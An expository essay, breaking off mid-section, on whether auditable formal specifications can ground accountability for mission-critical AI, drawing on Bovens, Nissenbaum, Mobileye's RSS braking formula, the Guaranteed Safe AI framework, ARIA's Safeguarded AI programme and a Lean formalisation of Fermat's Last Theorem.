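# Auditable formal specifications as a basis for accountability in mission-critical AI systems

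## Accountability, specifications and the argument that joins them

A formal specification is a statement, in a language with exact mathematical meaning, of what a system must and must not do and under which assumptions. Engineers have written such statements for decades, mostly for their own use, to find errors before a machine goes into service. A newer argument is that if people outside the organisation that built an AI system can read its specification and check the system against it, they can hold the builders and operators to account when the system fails. This argument combines an idea of accountability from political science with an idea of proof from computer science, and both fields use common words in narrow senses.

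### Mission-critical systems

A system is mission-critical when its failure defeats the purpose it serves or causes severe harm. Rocket control software is mission-critical in the first sense. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, describes the loss of the first Ariane 5, which the European Space Agency launched on 4 June 1996. Thirty-seven seconds into the flight, a routine that kept the rocket balanced on the ground, and had no use after lift-off, tried to convert a number into a format too small to hold it. The backup copy of the routine crashed first, and the active copy, which was running the same computation, crashed almost immediately afterwards. Working from bad data, the guidance software swung the engine nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that did not exist, and the rocket veered off course, broke up and destroyed itself. Direct losses were about $370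 million.

An electricity grid illustrates the second kind, severe harm to people who had no part in running the system. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys proposals to use agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out many steps on their own) in power systems, vehicles, computing centres and communication networks. A wrong action in these settings can cause cascading outages or injure someone, and the system may be unable to undo it.

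### What accountability is

In politics, "accountability" can mean almost any virtue of government. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a much narrower meaning. He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, as when a minister answers to parliament. Usually the actor first informs the forum, then the two debate, and finally the forum judges.

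Bovens wrote "consequences" where other scholars wrote "sanctions", because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but still obtains redress. Accountability requires that consequences be possible, even if nobody ever imposes them, because without that possibility the actor is only volunteering information.

Bovens lists political forums (parliaments, voters, the press), courts, administrative forums such as auditors and inspectors, professional bodies, and interest groups or the public at large. They want different information and apply different criteria, so an organisation may satisfy its auditor but fail in court. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous type because courts work from detailed standards in statute or precedent.

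Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the scheme to AI as a sequence of steps: a forum asks for an explanation, receives a response, debates it, judges and sanctions, and the developers then update the system. Kun adds the last step because accountability is meant to improve future conduct. Scholars disagree over who the actor is. *Follow the Norm* (2026) treats the AI system itself as a "proxy actor" whose stated reasons an auditor can assess, but does not claim that the system is morally culpable. Kroll argues that records may concern a machine, but whoever answers for it must be able to bear responsibility, and so must be a person or an organisation such as a company. The argument about formal specifications needs only Kroll's version, since the actors it concerns are the people and organisations that build, approve and operate the system.

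Four neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with accountability.

Responsibility is the broadest of them. Kroll notes that people ascribe it on grounds of cause, fault or duty. It can exist without a forum. For example, a judge has a duty to instruct the jury, but that duty alone does not make the judge answerable to any particular body.

Liability is a debt to someone who has suffered harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the accountable party, who steps forward to answer, from the liable party, who steps forward to compensate. Under strict liability, a company pays even if no one has shown that it did anything wrong. After the Ariane loss, the European Space Agency was plainly liable for the cost, but no individual or team within the project bore direct responsibility for the failure.

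Transparency gives a forum information, but Bovens does not count it as accountability, because publishing a document does not oblige any particular forum to scrutinise it. The information can also be insufficient. In Kroll's example of a computerised lottery, everyone understands the rule, but the operator can still run the draw a million times in private and announce the result it prefers.

Explainability means that someone can explain the system to the people it concerns. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) lists it separately from accountability, which it defines as being assessable by a third party and assigning responsibility for a failure. A bank may clearly explain to a rejected applicant why its model turned her down, but it remains unaccountable if she has nobody to take that explanation to.

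### Audit, specification, verification and validation

A forum rarely has the time or skill to inspect a complex system, so it relies on audits. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed et al., 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as its aim. "Independent" means that the assessors work separately from the engineers who built the system, though both may work for the same company. An external auditor, by the paper's definition, has no contract with the audited organisation, so a consultancy hired by the developer counts as internal. The auditor decides what harm to look for, names a standard, measures the system against it, and reports to those who can act. The standard may be loose, such as a list of ethical principles, or tight, such as a numerical threshold, and a formal specification would be among the tightest.

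Suppose a city will admit driverless cars only if they obey one rule. In English it reads: whenever a person is in the car's lane less than 30 metres ahead, the car must brake within half a second. In logic, with time in seconds and distance in metres:

∀t [ ( Person(t) ∧ d(t) < 30 ) → ∃u ( t ≤ u ≤ t + 0.5 ∧ Brake(u) ) ]

For every moment t, if a person is in the lane at t and the distance d(t) to that person is under 30, then the brakes are on at some moment u no more than half a second after t. The formula fixes when the half second starts, which the English sentence leaves open to argument. A usable specification would also list its assumptions, which are statements about the surroundings, the users or the hardware that must hold for the rule or its proof to apply. Here the assumptions might include that the cameras detect every person in the lane and that the brakes slow the car by at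 least 8 metres per second every second.

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, for example that the software applies the brakes in time in every situation the assumptions allow. Validation means showing that the specification expresses what people need. Kroll frames these as the questions of whether a system follows the rules and whether those are the right rules.

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 7 metres in the half second before it brakes and another 12 while stopping, so it halts some 11 metres short of a person standing still 30 metres ahead. At 100 kilometres an hour, it covers about 14 metres before braking and needs another 48 to stop, so it hits the person. Both cars satisfy the formula. So does a car that taps its brakes for an instant every half second and speeds up between taps. All three would pass verification, because the mistake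 is in the formula itself.

The guaranteed safe AI research programme combines similar parts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes them as a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces an auditable proof certificate.

Most protection for current AI systems comes instead from red-teaming, evaluations and safety filters, commonly called empirical safeguards because the support for them comes from observed behaviour. In red-teaming, people or programs play the attacker and try to provoke behaviour that the developer wants to prevent. In an evaluation, testers run the system on a chosen set of tasks or situations and score the results. A safety filter is a component, often a trained model, that screens a system's inputs or outputs and blocks what it classifies as dangerous.

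### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The demand for something firmer goes back to worries older than modern AI. In a 1996 essay, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that accountability was weakening as computers took over tasks from people, and that people were coming to see harm as the victim's bad luck. Nissenbaum attributed this to four barriers. In 2022, Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restated those barriers for systems that learn from data.

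"Many hands" is the difficulty of finding whom to blame when many people contributed to a failure. No single person at a software company makes all the decisions. Several groups write the software, it depends on other companies' software, and the hardware may also be at fault. The Ariane inquiry spread responsibility over programmers, designers, requirements engineers, test engineers and project managers, many of whom could have exposed the fault beforehand. Machine learning adds the people who framed the task, gathered the data, chose the model and monitored it in use. A firm may also start from a general-purpose model that another company trained, and then it is unclear who had to say what the model was fit for. Bovens describes the same problem in government and four ways for a forum to deal with it: address the organisation as a whole, its head, any member of it, or each individual in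 proportion to their contribution. The last is the fairest but requires the most knowledge of who did what.

"Bugs" become a barrier to accountability once everyone accepts errors as a natural hazard of programming, because no one is then at fault for any particular error. Better debugging tools can narrow the range of excusable errors by making once-unavoidable mistakes preventable, so that making them becomes negligent. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning has widened that range, because a certain rate of misclassification is inherent in the method and a developer can use this to excuse a careless modelling choice.

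People also use computers as scapegoats. When a machine takes over work from a person in a position of responsibility, people tend to stop their inquiry at the machine. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Engineers can now use mathematical guarantees in the same way. Suppose they show that a tumour detector is right 94 per cent of the time, and it proves equally accurate in hospitals. Each missed tumour then falls within the stated margin, and the engineers can answer every complaint by pointing out that the system performs as promised. The guarantee makes that margin seem unavoidable, although people chose it. Anyone who bases accountability on mathematical guarantees has to address this use of them.

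The fourth barrier is ownership without liability. Software vendors claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim responsibility for those products in the licence terms. Some providers of learned systems deny independent auditors access on grounds of trade secrecy. Makers of robots and vehicles shift blame to the human user, and Cooper and colleagues cite accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot as an example.

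### The argument in six premises

The case for auditable formal specifications is an attempt to get past these barriers. It has six premises.

1. Accountability needs a standard stated in advance and a forum able to apply it. Without a standard, actor and forum are left to argue after the accident about what the system should have done, and the actor usually knows far more about the system. Cooper and colleagues give professional standards of care this role, as a baseline from which a reviewer can measure departures. The contested words are "in advance". Kroll holds that an overseer can also separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct case by case, after the event, where nobody could have written the rule beforehand.

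2. A formal specification can state that standard and its assumptions so that outsiders can examine it. An early form of the idea appears in *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), by Kroll and colleagues, who advised policymakers to think about computer systems in terms of invariants, facts that stay true whatever the input. An overseer who knows which facts matter can demand assurance of those and let the owner keep the rest of the system secret. To object to the 30-metre rule, a cyclists' association needs the formula and the assumptions about cameras and brakes. It does not need the car's source code.

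3. Its writers can make it express what people meant. Whoever wrote the braking rule wanted cars not to run people over, and wrote something weaker. The premise is that people can find and repair such gaps before they matter. Distances and speeds are the easier material. With a notion like fairness, Kroll observes, the parties may agree on the word and disagree about how to realise it, and then there is no single meaning for the formula to capture.

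4. Outsiders can check that the running system meets it. A proof concerns a mathematical description of a program; the car on the road also has chips, sensors and perhaps a trained network that its maker updated last week. The check must also work for someone who does not trust the maker, since oversight is worthless, as Kroll insists, if the party under review can fake compliance. Proof certificates are meant to help here: they are records of a proof that an independent program can check, whoever produced them.

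5. After a failure, the recorded premises and reasoning show what went wrong and who answers for it. *The Missing Layer* (2026) works out the minimum that the records must contain. Let F be a specification with version identifier v(F), and let A(d) be the audit record of a decision d that the system made under F. Suppose that A(d) always contains v(F), and that v(F) always leads to a stored text and to the authority responsible for it. An investigator can then get from any decision to the rule behind it in two look-ups, from the record to the version and from the version to the text. If the record lacks the version, the first look-up fails, and only evidence from outside the audit trail can make the connection. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, and it ties a decision to a rule without yet explaining the accident. Premise 5 asks for more. If a driverless car hits someone,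 the records should reveal whether the cameras missed the person (a false assumption, for which whoever vouched for the cameras answers), whether the software braked late (a departure from the specification, for which its developers answer), or whether 30 metres was too short (a bad rule, for which the city answers).

6. Empirical safeguards alone do not provide this. Tests cover the situations that somebody tried, and a good score leaves open what the system was obliged to do in the others. The word "alone" matters, because the premise allows red-teaming and evaluations as evidence beside a specification, for instance evidence that the cameras do detect people.

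The conclusion drawn from these premises is that auditable formal specifications are a basis for accountability in mission-critical AI, and that empirical safeguards cannot replace them. Specifications would reduce three of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability. The problem of many hands would become a list of named parties, each answering for a particular assumption or component. A bug would be a departure from a written rule. Blaming the computer would be harder once a person or body had approved what it was supposed to do, including any margin of error. The fourth barrier, licence terms that disclaim liability, is a matter for law. The argument addresses it only by requiring that the forum in premise 1 have the power to impose consequences regardless of the licence.

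The argument that specifications support accountability depends on each of premises 1 to 5. If premise 4 fails for some class of systems, such as large neural networks, even an excellent specification for those systems gives a forum a clear standard but no way of knowing whether anyone has met it. If premise 6 were false, specifications might still support accountability, but a developer could reasonably choose a cheaper way of providing it.

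## What a formal specification states, and what it assumes

The 30-metre braking rule fails at motorway speed because it sets the same distance at every speed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a rule that calculates the distance from the speeds of both cars. The rule is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a scheme from Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology. RSS is a convenient test of premise 2, the claim that a specification can set out a standard and its assumptions for outsiders to examine, because its central rule fits on one line and anyone with a calculator can find out what the rule depends on.

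### The safe following distance

RSS starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when doing things that could hurt others. Courts decide what is reasonable case by case, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted an interpretation exact enough for a machine. They aimed for a car that never causes an accident, but ruled out promising that it would never be in one, because a car boxed in by motorway traffic cannot stop a neighbour from swerving into it. They wrote down five common-sense rules and expressed each mathematically. The simplest is not to hit someone from behind, and others include not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor.

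Suppose one car follows another in a single lane and the front car brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to react and, in the worst case, is still accelerating during that moment. Then it brakes too, and both cars slow to a stop. The distance between them was safe if they do not touch even then. The smallest safe distance d, measured from bumper to bumper, is:

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

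- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars when the front car starts to brake.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car will accelerate during the response time.
- b_min is the least deceleration the rear car will achieve once it brakes.
- b_max is the greatest deceleration of the front car.

The terms v_r·ρ and ½·a·ρ² together give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The next term is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term, the distance the front car covers while stopping, is subtracted. When the front car is pulling away so fast that any gap is enough, the result is negative, and max(0, …) sets it to zero.

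The proof compares only where the two cars stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues justify this by noting that the rear car brakes more gently than the front one. After their speeds become equal, the front car is slower, and the gap shrinks until both stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. An inductive argument extends this to a whole journey. If the rear car brakes properly every time the gap becomes too small, each episode ends without a collision and the next begins from a safe distance.

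Take both cars at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), with a response time of 1 second, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. Then:

d = 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres

Raising b_min from 4 to 6 cuts the rear car's braking distance from 128 metres to about 85, and the safe distance to about 60. The road and the speeds are the same, so the reduction of more than 40 metres comes entirely from what someone has claimed about the rear car's brakes and tyres.

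If b_min is 4 m/s² again but the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the front car stops in 45 metres and the rear car needs a gap of 114 metres. A rear car following at the 102.75 metres the rule requires is 11.25 metres short of the distance it needs, and it hits the stationary car at about 34 kilometres an hour. The crash does not refute the proof, because the proof covers only front cars that brake at 8 m/s² or less.

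### An assumption inside the proof

The formula also assumes that b_min is less than b_max, because the argument that the gap is smallest at the start or the end holds only if this is true. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this inequality in the middle of the proof but do not include it in the definition of a safe distance or in the statement of the formula.

This omission can make the formula's minimum gap unsafe. Suppose a car that always brakes at 8 metres per second squared follows a laden lorry that cannot brake harder than 5, both at 30 metres per second, with the same response time and acceleration as before. The formula gives a minimum gap of 30 + 1 + 64 − 90 = 5 metres. But the car closes on the lorry by nearly 12 metres before their speeds match, so if it starts 5 metres back, it hits the lorry while both are still moving. These values are plausible, because Shalev-Shwartz and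 colleagues suggest a larger b_min for robotic cars, which brake better than human drivers do. The formula is easy to fix by also checking the gap at the moment of equal speed, but an outsider who looked only at the listed parameters would not know it needed fixing.

A theorem prover is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from premises its user has stated, which makes this kind of slip harder. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS in the prover KeYmaera X and proves that cars following RSS do not collide along the lane. It also derives monitors from the formal model to measure how closely simulated cars match the model's predictions. Engineers can trace counterexamples from the simulation back to the model.

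### Who answers after a crash

An investigator who has both cars' logs can compare each assumption with what happened. In the table, only one assumption is false at a time. Both cars start at 30 metres per second with a gap of 102.75 metres between them.

| Assumption | Assumed | Actual | Gap needed | Who has to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time ρ | 1 s | 1.5 s | 127 m | The rear car's maker |
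| Acceleration while responding, a | 2 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 111 m | The rear car's maker |
| Rear car's braking, b_min | 4 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 145 m | The maker, the owner if the brakes were worn, or the regulator if its value took no account of rain |
| Front car's braking, b_max | 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 114 m | The front driver, and the regulator that chose 8 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. The values determine what every driver, human or robotic, may assume about everyone else, and the company that sells the car has an interest in what they are.

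When the gap becomes unsafe, RSS requires a "proper response" from each car. The rear car may take its response time, during which it must not accelerate at more than *a*, and must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than *b_max*. If the cars collide, whoever broke these rules is responsible. The front driver thus has a duty to behave as the rear driver is allowed to assume. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes this explicit by rewriting the scheme in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Its version includes an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively.

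The last row of the table gives an odd result. A woman brakes at 10 because a child has run into the road, a driverless car hits her from behind, and under RSS she is responsible. The driverless car may also be responsible, because the scheme requires any driver who can avoid an accident without causing another to do so, even when somebody else is at fault. Had the car braked at 4.5 instead of 4, it would have stopped about 3 metres short of her. If its brakes were capable of that, its maker shares the responsibility. But the scheme assigns responsibility only to road users, so a court or parliament would have to consider separately whether the regulator is responsible for picking 8 knowing that some cars can brake harder.

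RSS does not always identify someone responsible for an accident. Suppose a car is following another at a safe distance on a motorway. The car ahead swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the follower, who could not see that vehicle, crashes into it. The follower is blameless because RSS lets it assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front. The swerving car broke the rules but was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that no one may be clearly responsible for such an accident, although they prove that it cannot happen if everybody obeys the rules. Under Premise 5, the records should show who answers for a failure. Complete records of this crash would establish exactly what happened, but the parties would still have to argue about who should answer for it.

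RSS also covers only the decisions a car makes when its hardware and software are working. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately. If the sensors had reported a gap of 103 metres when the true gap was 80, every entry in the table could be correct and the car would still crash.

### Assumptions as an industry standard

In April 2022 the IEEE, an international engineering association that publishes technical standards, issued IEEE 2846, a standard on assumptions of this kind. For each of a set of driving scenarios, it defines a minimum set of assumptions about what other road users may foreseeably do. According to IEEE's working group, developers "shall" consider these assumptions when they build the safety models of automated driving systems. For a car following another, one assumption would likely be how hard the car ahead might brake. The standard also has a non-binding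 part that offers methods for checking whether a safety model takes the minimum set into account.

IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) gives developers guidance on finding reasonable numerical values for each assumption, updating them as a traffic situation unfolds, and validating the choice. The working group has also published a review of research on how road users move, so a developer who assumes a limit of 8 can compare it with measurements.

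The standard partly meets the requirement in premise 2. Its list of assumptions is available to the whole industry, so a developer cannot claim that nobody had considered that the car ahead might brake. But the standard requires developers only to consider each assumption, not to publish the value they chose for it, and a forum needs that value. The working group also excludes errors of perception and prediction from the standard's scope and states that compliance does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. A manufacturer that cites IEEE 2846 after a crash therefore accounts for little beyond its assumptions about other drivers.

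### Environment model, safety specification and verifier

The same structure appears in a much broader set of proposals. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* builds its framework from an environment model (which it calls a world model), a safety specification and a verifier. The environment model predicts how the AI system's outputs would affect the world. The safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a guarantee, such as a proof certificate or an upper limit on the probability of a violation, that the system meets the specification in the world as modelled.

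In the driving example, the environment model is two cars in a lane, neither reversing, with limits on how sharply each can brake or accelerate. The specification is that they never touch. The written proof serves as the verifier, showing that the specification holds if the rear car keeps its distance and brakes as the rule requires. Without an environment model, a specification could cover only the system's inputs and outputs, such as the car sending a signal to the brakes whenever a sensor reading falls below 100. People care about collisions, and determining whether that signal prevents one requires a description of brakes, tyres and other drivers.

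The framework requires the model to include every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate it, which means allowing for at least everything that can really happen and usually more. RSS partly does this for the front driver. It allows every pattern of braking up to b_max, without predicting when she will brake or how hard, and the proof has to work for all of them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends over-approximating human behaviour in general, because it may be impossible to build a model of a person that is both accurate and readable.

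The paper also ranks environment models by how much safety each would provide. At the lowest level, there is no model, and the assumptions are implicit in the training data. Above that are trained black-box simulators, then models that human experts have fully audited, and then models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. For accountability, the most important difference is between the black boxes and the audited models. If an assumption exists only as a pattern in training data, nobody wrote it down or approved it, so a forum has nobody to question about it.

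### The objection that a proof is about a model

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, objects that their guarantees concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world (quoted in Nora Ammann, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). In his example, the Perseverance mission to Mars, engineers had a guarantee that the lander's software would run as designed, but no proof that the craft would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the software. Dickson adds that predicting the physical world requires detailed data on its starting state, which nobody will have, so any guarantee is likely to hold only for short periods.

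Ammann, who now directs a British research programme on guaranteed safety, accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that a model can be useful without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is true whether the temperature is 20 or 45, and a proof that works for every temperature below 50 works for the real one. Such a model needs only rough information about the starting state.

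Ammann proposes monitoring at run time in case the model still turns out to be wrong. A monitor compares what the system observes with what the model allows, and switches control to a simpler, more cautious backup when they diverge. Ammann also describes a design in which the main controller never has to be proved safe, because the verifier checks only that the backup could recover from the state the main controller is about to put the system in. The safe following distance can work the same way. A trained network may choose the car's speed, even if nobody understands how, as long as the gap remains large enough for emergency braking to succeed.

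The following-distance formula shows the limits of this reply. Over-approximating the front car's braking works and adds fairly little distance, since assuming 10 m/s² instead of 8 adds 11.25 metres. The most cautious assumption is that the front car can stop dead, which makes b_max infinite and removes the last term of the formula. The distance is then 159 metres, and no braking by the car ahead can make it too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this extreme because traffic could not flow normally. They observe that motorway drivers commonly keep much less than 45 metres, so even 102.75 metres would strike most people as timid. A regulator could require 159 metres, but would have to defend the congestion it caused.

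The rear car's own braking is harder to handle, because the required distance grows without limit as b_min approaches zero. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 1 metre per second squared while the front car has good grip, the required distance is 487 metres. No practical distance is safe on every surface, so the model has to assume some minimum grip, and the car's safety then depends on detecting when that assumption fails.

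Monitoring can deal with this if the grip worsens before an emergency. Suppose rain reduces the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 while both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second. The safe distance rises to 145 metres, so the rear car is now too close. If it brakes gently for 2 seconds, slowing to 26 metres per second, the safe distance falls to about 101 metres and the existing gap is sufficient again, but the car is unprotected during those 2 seconds. This also assumes that the car can measure its grip without an emergency stop, and somebody has to vouch for that too.

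Monitoring is much less useful when the front car brakes harder than the model allows, because by the time the sensors register a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared, the front car is already stopping. The backup can prevent the crash only if the car can brake harder than the model assumed, as with the extra half a metre per second squared that would have saved the woman who braked for the child. A monitor also cannot react to a vehicle that the sensors have missed, since nothing it observes contradicts the model. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent sensing systems to detect every object. This makes a miss less likely but adds the assumption that the systems will not fail together.

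*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* shows how to quantify the remaining doubt. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a proof relative to the model gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the specification holds in reality. With an ε of one in a million and ten steps a second, an hour's driving has 36,000 steps and the lower bound is about 96.5 per cent. Even a tiny ε therefore leaves considerable doubt over a whole journey, which supports Dickson's point about short periods. A proof cannot supply the value of ε, so somebody has to estimate it from observation and defend the estimate.

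Ammann considers the approach best suited to domains that science understands well and that are not chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. Driving falls between the two because the physics of braking is well understood, but the decision to brake belongs to one driver, whose behavior is not averaged over many people.

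Dickson is right that no proof fully covers what happens on the road, and Ammann's methods narrow that gap without closing it. Her other argument matters more for accountability. Every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, but formal specification requires people to write them down. A manufacturer that has only driven a test car for a million miles also assumes the car ahead won't brake too hard, but has never had to state a limit. Once the specification gives that limit as 8, an outsider can dispute the figure before anyone is hurt. A separate difficulty is whether the specification captures what its writers meant by safety.

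### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to put the framework into practice was meant to produce evidence on this dispute. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme that began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, first author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in the physical economy under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper", a layer that verifies its outputs first.

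Shortly before applications closed, ARIA halted its selection of a dedicated machine-learning team. It explained in November 2025 that the programme's leaders now expected ordinary commercial progress to supply most of the capabilities the team would have developed (ARIA, 2025). In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million moved from that work to software tools for writing and checking formal models. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

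By late 2026 the programme was divided into tools and applications, with the applications concentrated on cybersecurity. Ammann had become programme director and Dalrymple a technical adviser. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, with £22 million in total funding, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. ARIA cancelled a second round of funding for cyber-physical applications (software that controls physical processes) but is letting the first-round projects finish. The team on one of these has interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of how it operates. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

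ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, and does not claim that modelling the physical world proved too hard. Ammann's thesis still names energy and transport among the later targets. But the framework is easier to apply to cybersecurity than to physical systems, because much of the environment in cybersecurity is other software, which people can describe exactly. Because the second round was cancelled, the programme will provide less evidence on whether an environment model of a power grid or a road can support a guarantee that outsiders should trust.

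Ammann's thesis also argues that, in any application, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI systems take over the writing and checking of proofs. She wants people to audit those specifications and assumptions with particular care, so the programme's goals include tools for finding hidden assumptions and surprising edge cases. Such tools would have to find things like the inequality buried in the RSS proof.

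## What makes a specification auditable

As the case of RSS shows, publishing a rule in exact language is not enough to let outsiders audit it.

Current definitions of auditability mostly concern the AI system and take for granted the standard that auditors apply to it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of an AI system to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. The paper distinguishes auditability from transparency and explainability, because an auditor with good logs and documents can assess a system that is neither transparent nor explainable.

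A companion report to the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) uses a narrower notion of auditability. It lists auditability as one of ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, and the principle concerns whether an investigator can reconstruct what an agent did. Traceable identity and legibility are separate principles, and the main report discusses specification and verification in a chapter on developing systems.

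Reconstruction establishes the facts of a case, but it does not supply the rule for judging them. A complete log may show that a car began to brake 0.7 seconds after a person stepped into its lane, but an auditor cannot determine whether that was too late without a rule for how soon the car must brake.

Verma and colleagues also quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who in 1996 described an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". On this view, people produce auditability by agreeing on what to record and what to accept as evidence. RSS, for example, makes careful driving auditable by defining it as a distance that an inspector can measure. But the agreed standard may drift towards whatever is easy to check. If a benefits office can prove that its software applies the rate table correctly, auditors may check only the table and never whether claimants understood the form.

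### Seven conditions and how to test them

For the purposes of accountability, a specification is auditable if it meets the seven conditions below.

| Condition | Test | What formal language contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Competent outsiders, given the text and a set of described situations, can say which ones it forbids | One meaning for each clause, but fewer people who can read it |
| Assumptions listed | Someone can rebuild the safety claim from the listed assumptions alone | A proof checker rejects any step that needs an unlisted premise |
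| Traceable | For any clause picked at random, the records name the need behind it and the person or body that approved it | Nothing |
| Fixed versions | For any past date, anyone can find the one text that was in force | Very little, since ordinary documents can carry version numbers too |
| Decidable compliance | Two assessors with the same record of events, working separately, reach the same verdict | A great deal, since a program can often compute the verdict |
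| Access | The auditor can get the text, the records and the tools to repeat the check, even if the developer objects | Nothing |
| Contestable | Someone the rule affects can object, somebody has to answer, and the text can change as a result | A definite target for the objection, but nobody to hear it |

Formal language helps most with deciding compliance. Suppose a log shows two cars at 30 metres per second with a gap of 100 metres, where RSS requires 102.75 metres. After its one-second response time, the rear car must brake at 4 metres per second squared or harder. If the log shows that it reached that rate after 0.9 seconds and held it until the gap was safe again, the car complied, and a short program can check this. Two assessors given only the instruction to "keep a safe distance" could disagree about the same log.

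A specification is auditable only if every term in its formula corresponds to something in the record. The rule ∀t [ Driving(t) → Reasonable(t) ] is formal, but an auditor can't check it until somebody defines "Reasonable". The audit's result also applies only to the recorded journey. Determining whether a program will comply on every possible journey is much harder, and no algorithm can answer questions of that kind for all programs.

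Formal language makes a specification harder to read for most of the people it affects. A cyclists' association can hire a logician, but few cyclists can read the formula themselves. The publisher can add an explanation in English, but must then state which text prevails when the two differ. Otherwise, the explanation brings back the ambiguity that the formula removed.

Whether people can trace a specification's clauses, read them and object to them depends on institutions. For example, a manufacturer can comply with IEEE 2846 without publishing the braking limit it assumed. Laws such as the EU AI Act can require documentation, and cryptography can let an auditor confirm that a system followed a secret rule, but people cannot object to the content of a rule they are not allowed to see.

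### Exact but unreadable: a network's weights

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training has set inside it, and they determine its output for any input. They could therefore pass for an extremely precise specification. Imagine a network so small that it brakes whenever

0.8·v − 0.3·d + 2 > 0

where v is the speed in metres per second and d is the distance in metres to the car ahead. Anyone can rearrange this and find that at 30 metres per second the car brakes when the gap falls below about 87 metres. An outsider can compare that figure with the RSS distance and object to it.

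The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about" and says that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond the reach of verification tools. It also warns against treating the numbers inside a network as real numbers. Computers round after every operation, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The network's behaviour therefore depends on both its weights and the arithmetic of the machine that runs it.

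Weights fail other conditions even when the network is tiny. Training produced the 0.3 in the formula above. An auditor can ask who selected the training data, but no one chose 0.3, so no one can explain the choice. And if the weights are the specification, the network always complies, even if it drives a car into people, because it is being compared with itself. A usable specification for a neural network has to be a separate, much shorter statement of what the network may do.

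### A one-line statement with a 13-million-line proof

Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme case of a short statement with an unreadable proof. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* announced a version of the proof that a computer can check from beginning to end. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote it for Lean, a theorem prover whose core program, the kernel, checks each proof.

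Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes the run, in which a team of Claude agents worked for eleven days in August and proved 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. In logical notation, with all variables standing for whole numbers, the goal is roughly:

∀a, b, c, n [ ( a > 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ c > 0 ∧ n > 2 ) → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ ]

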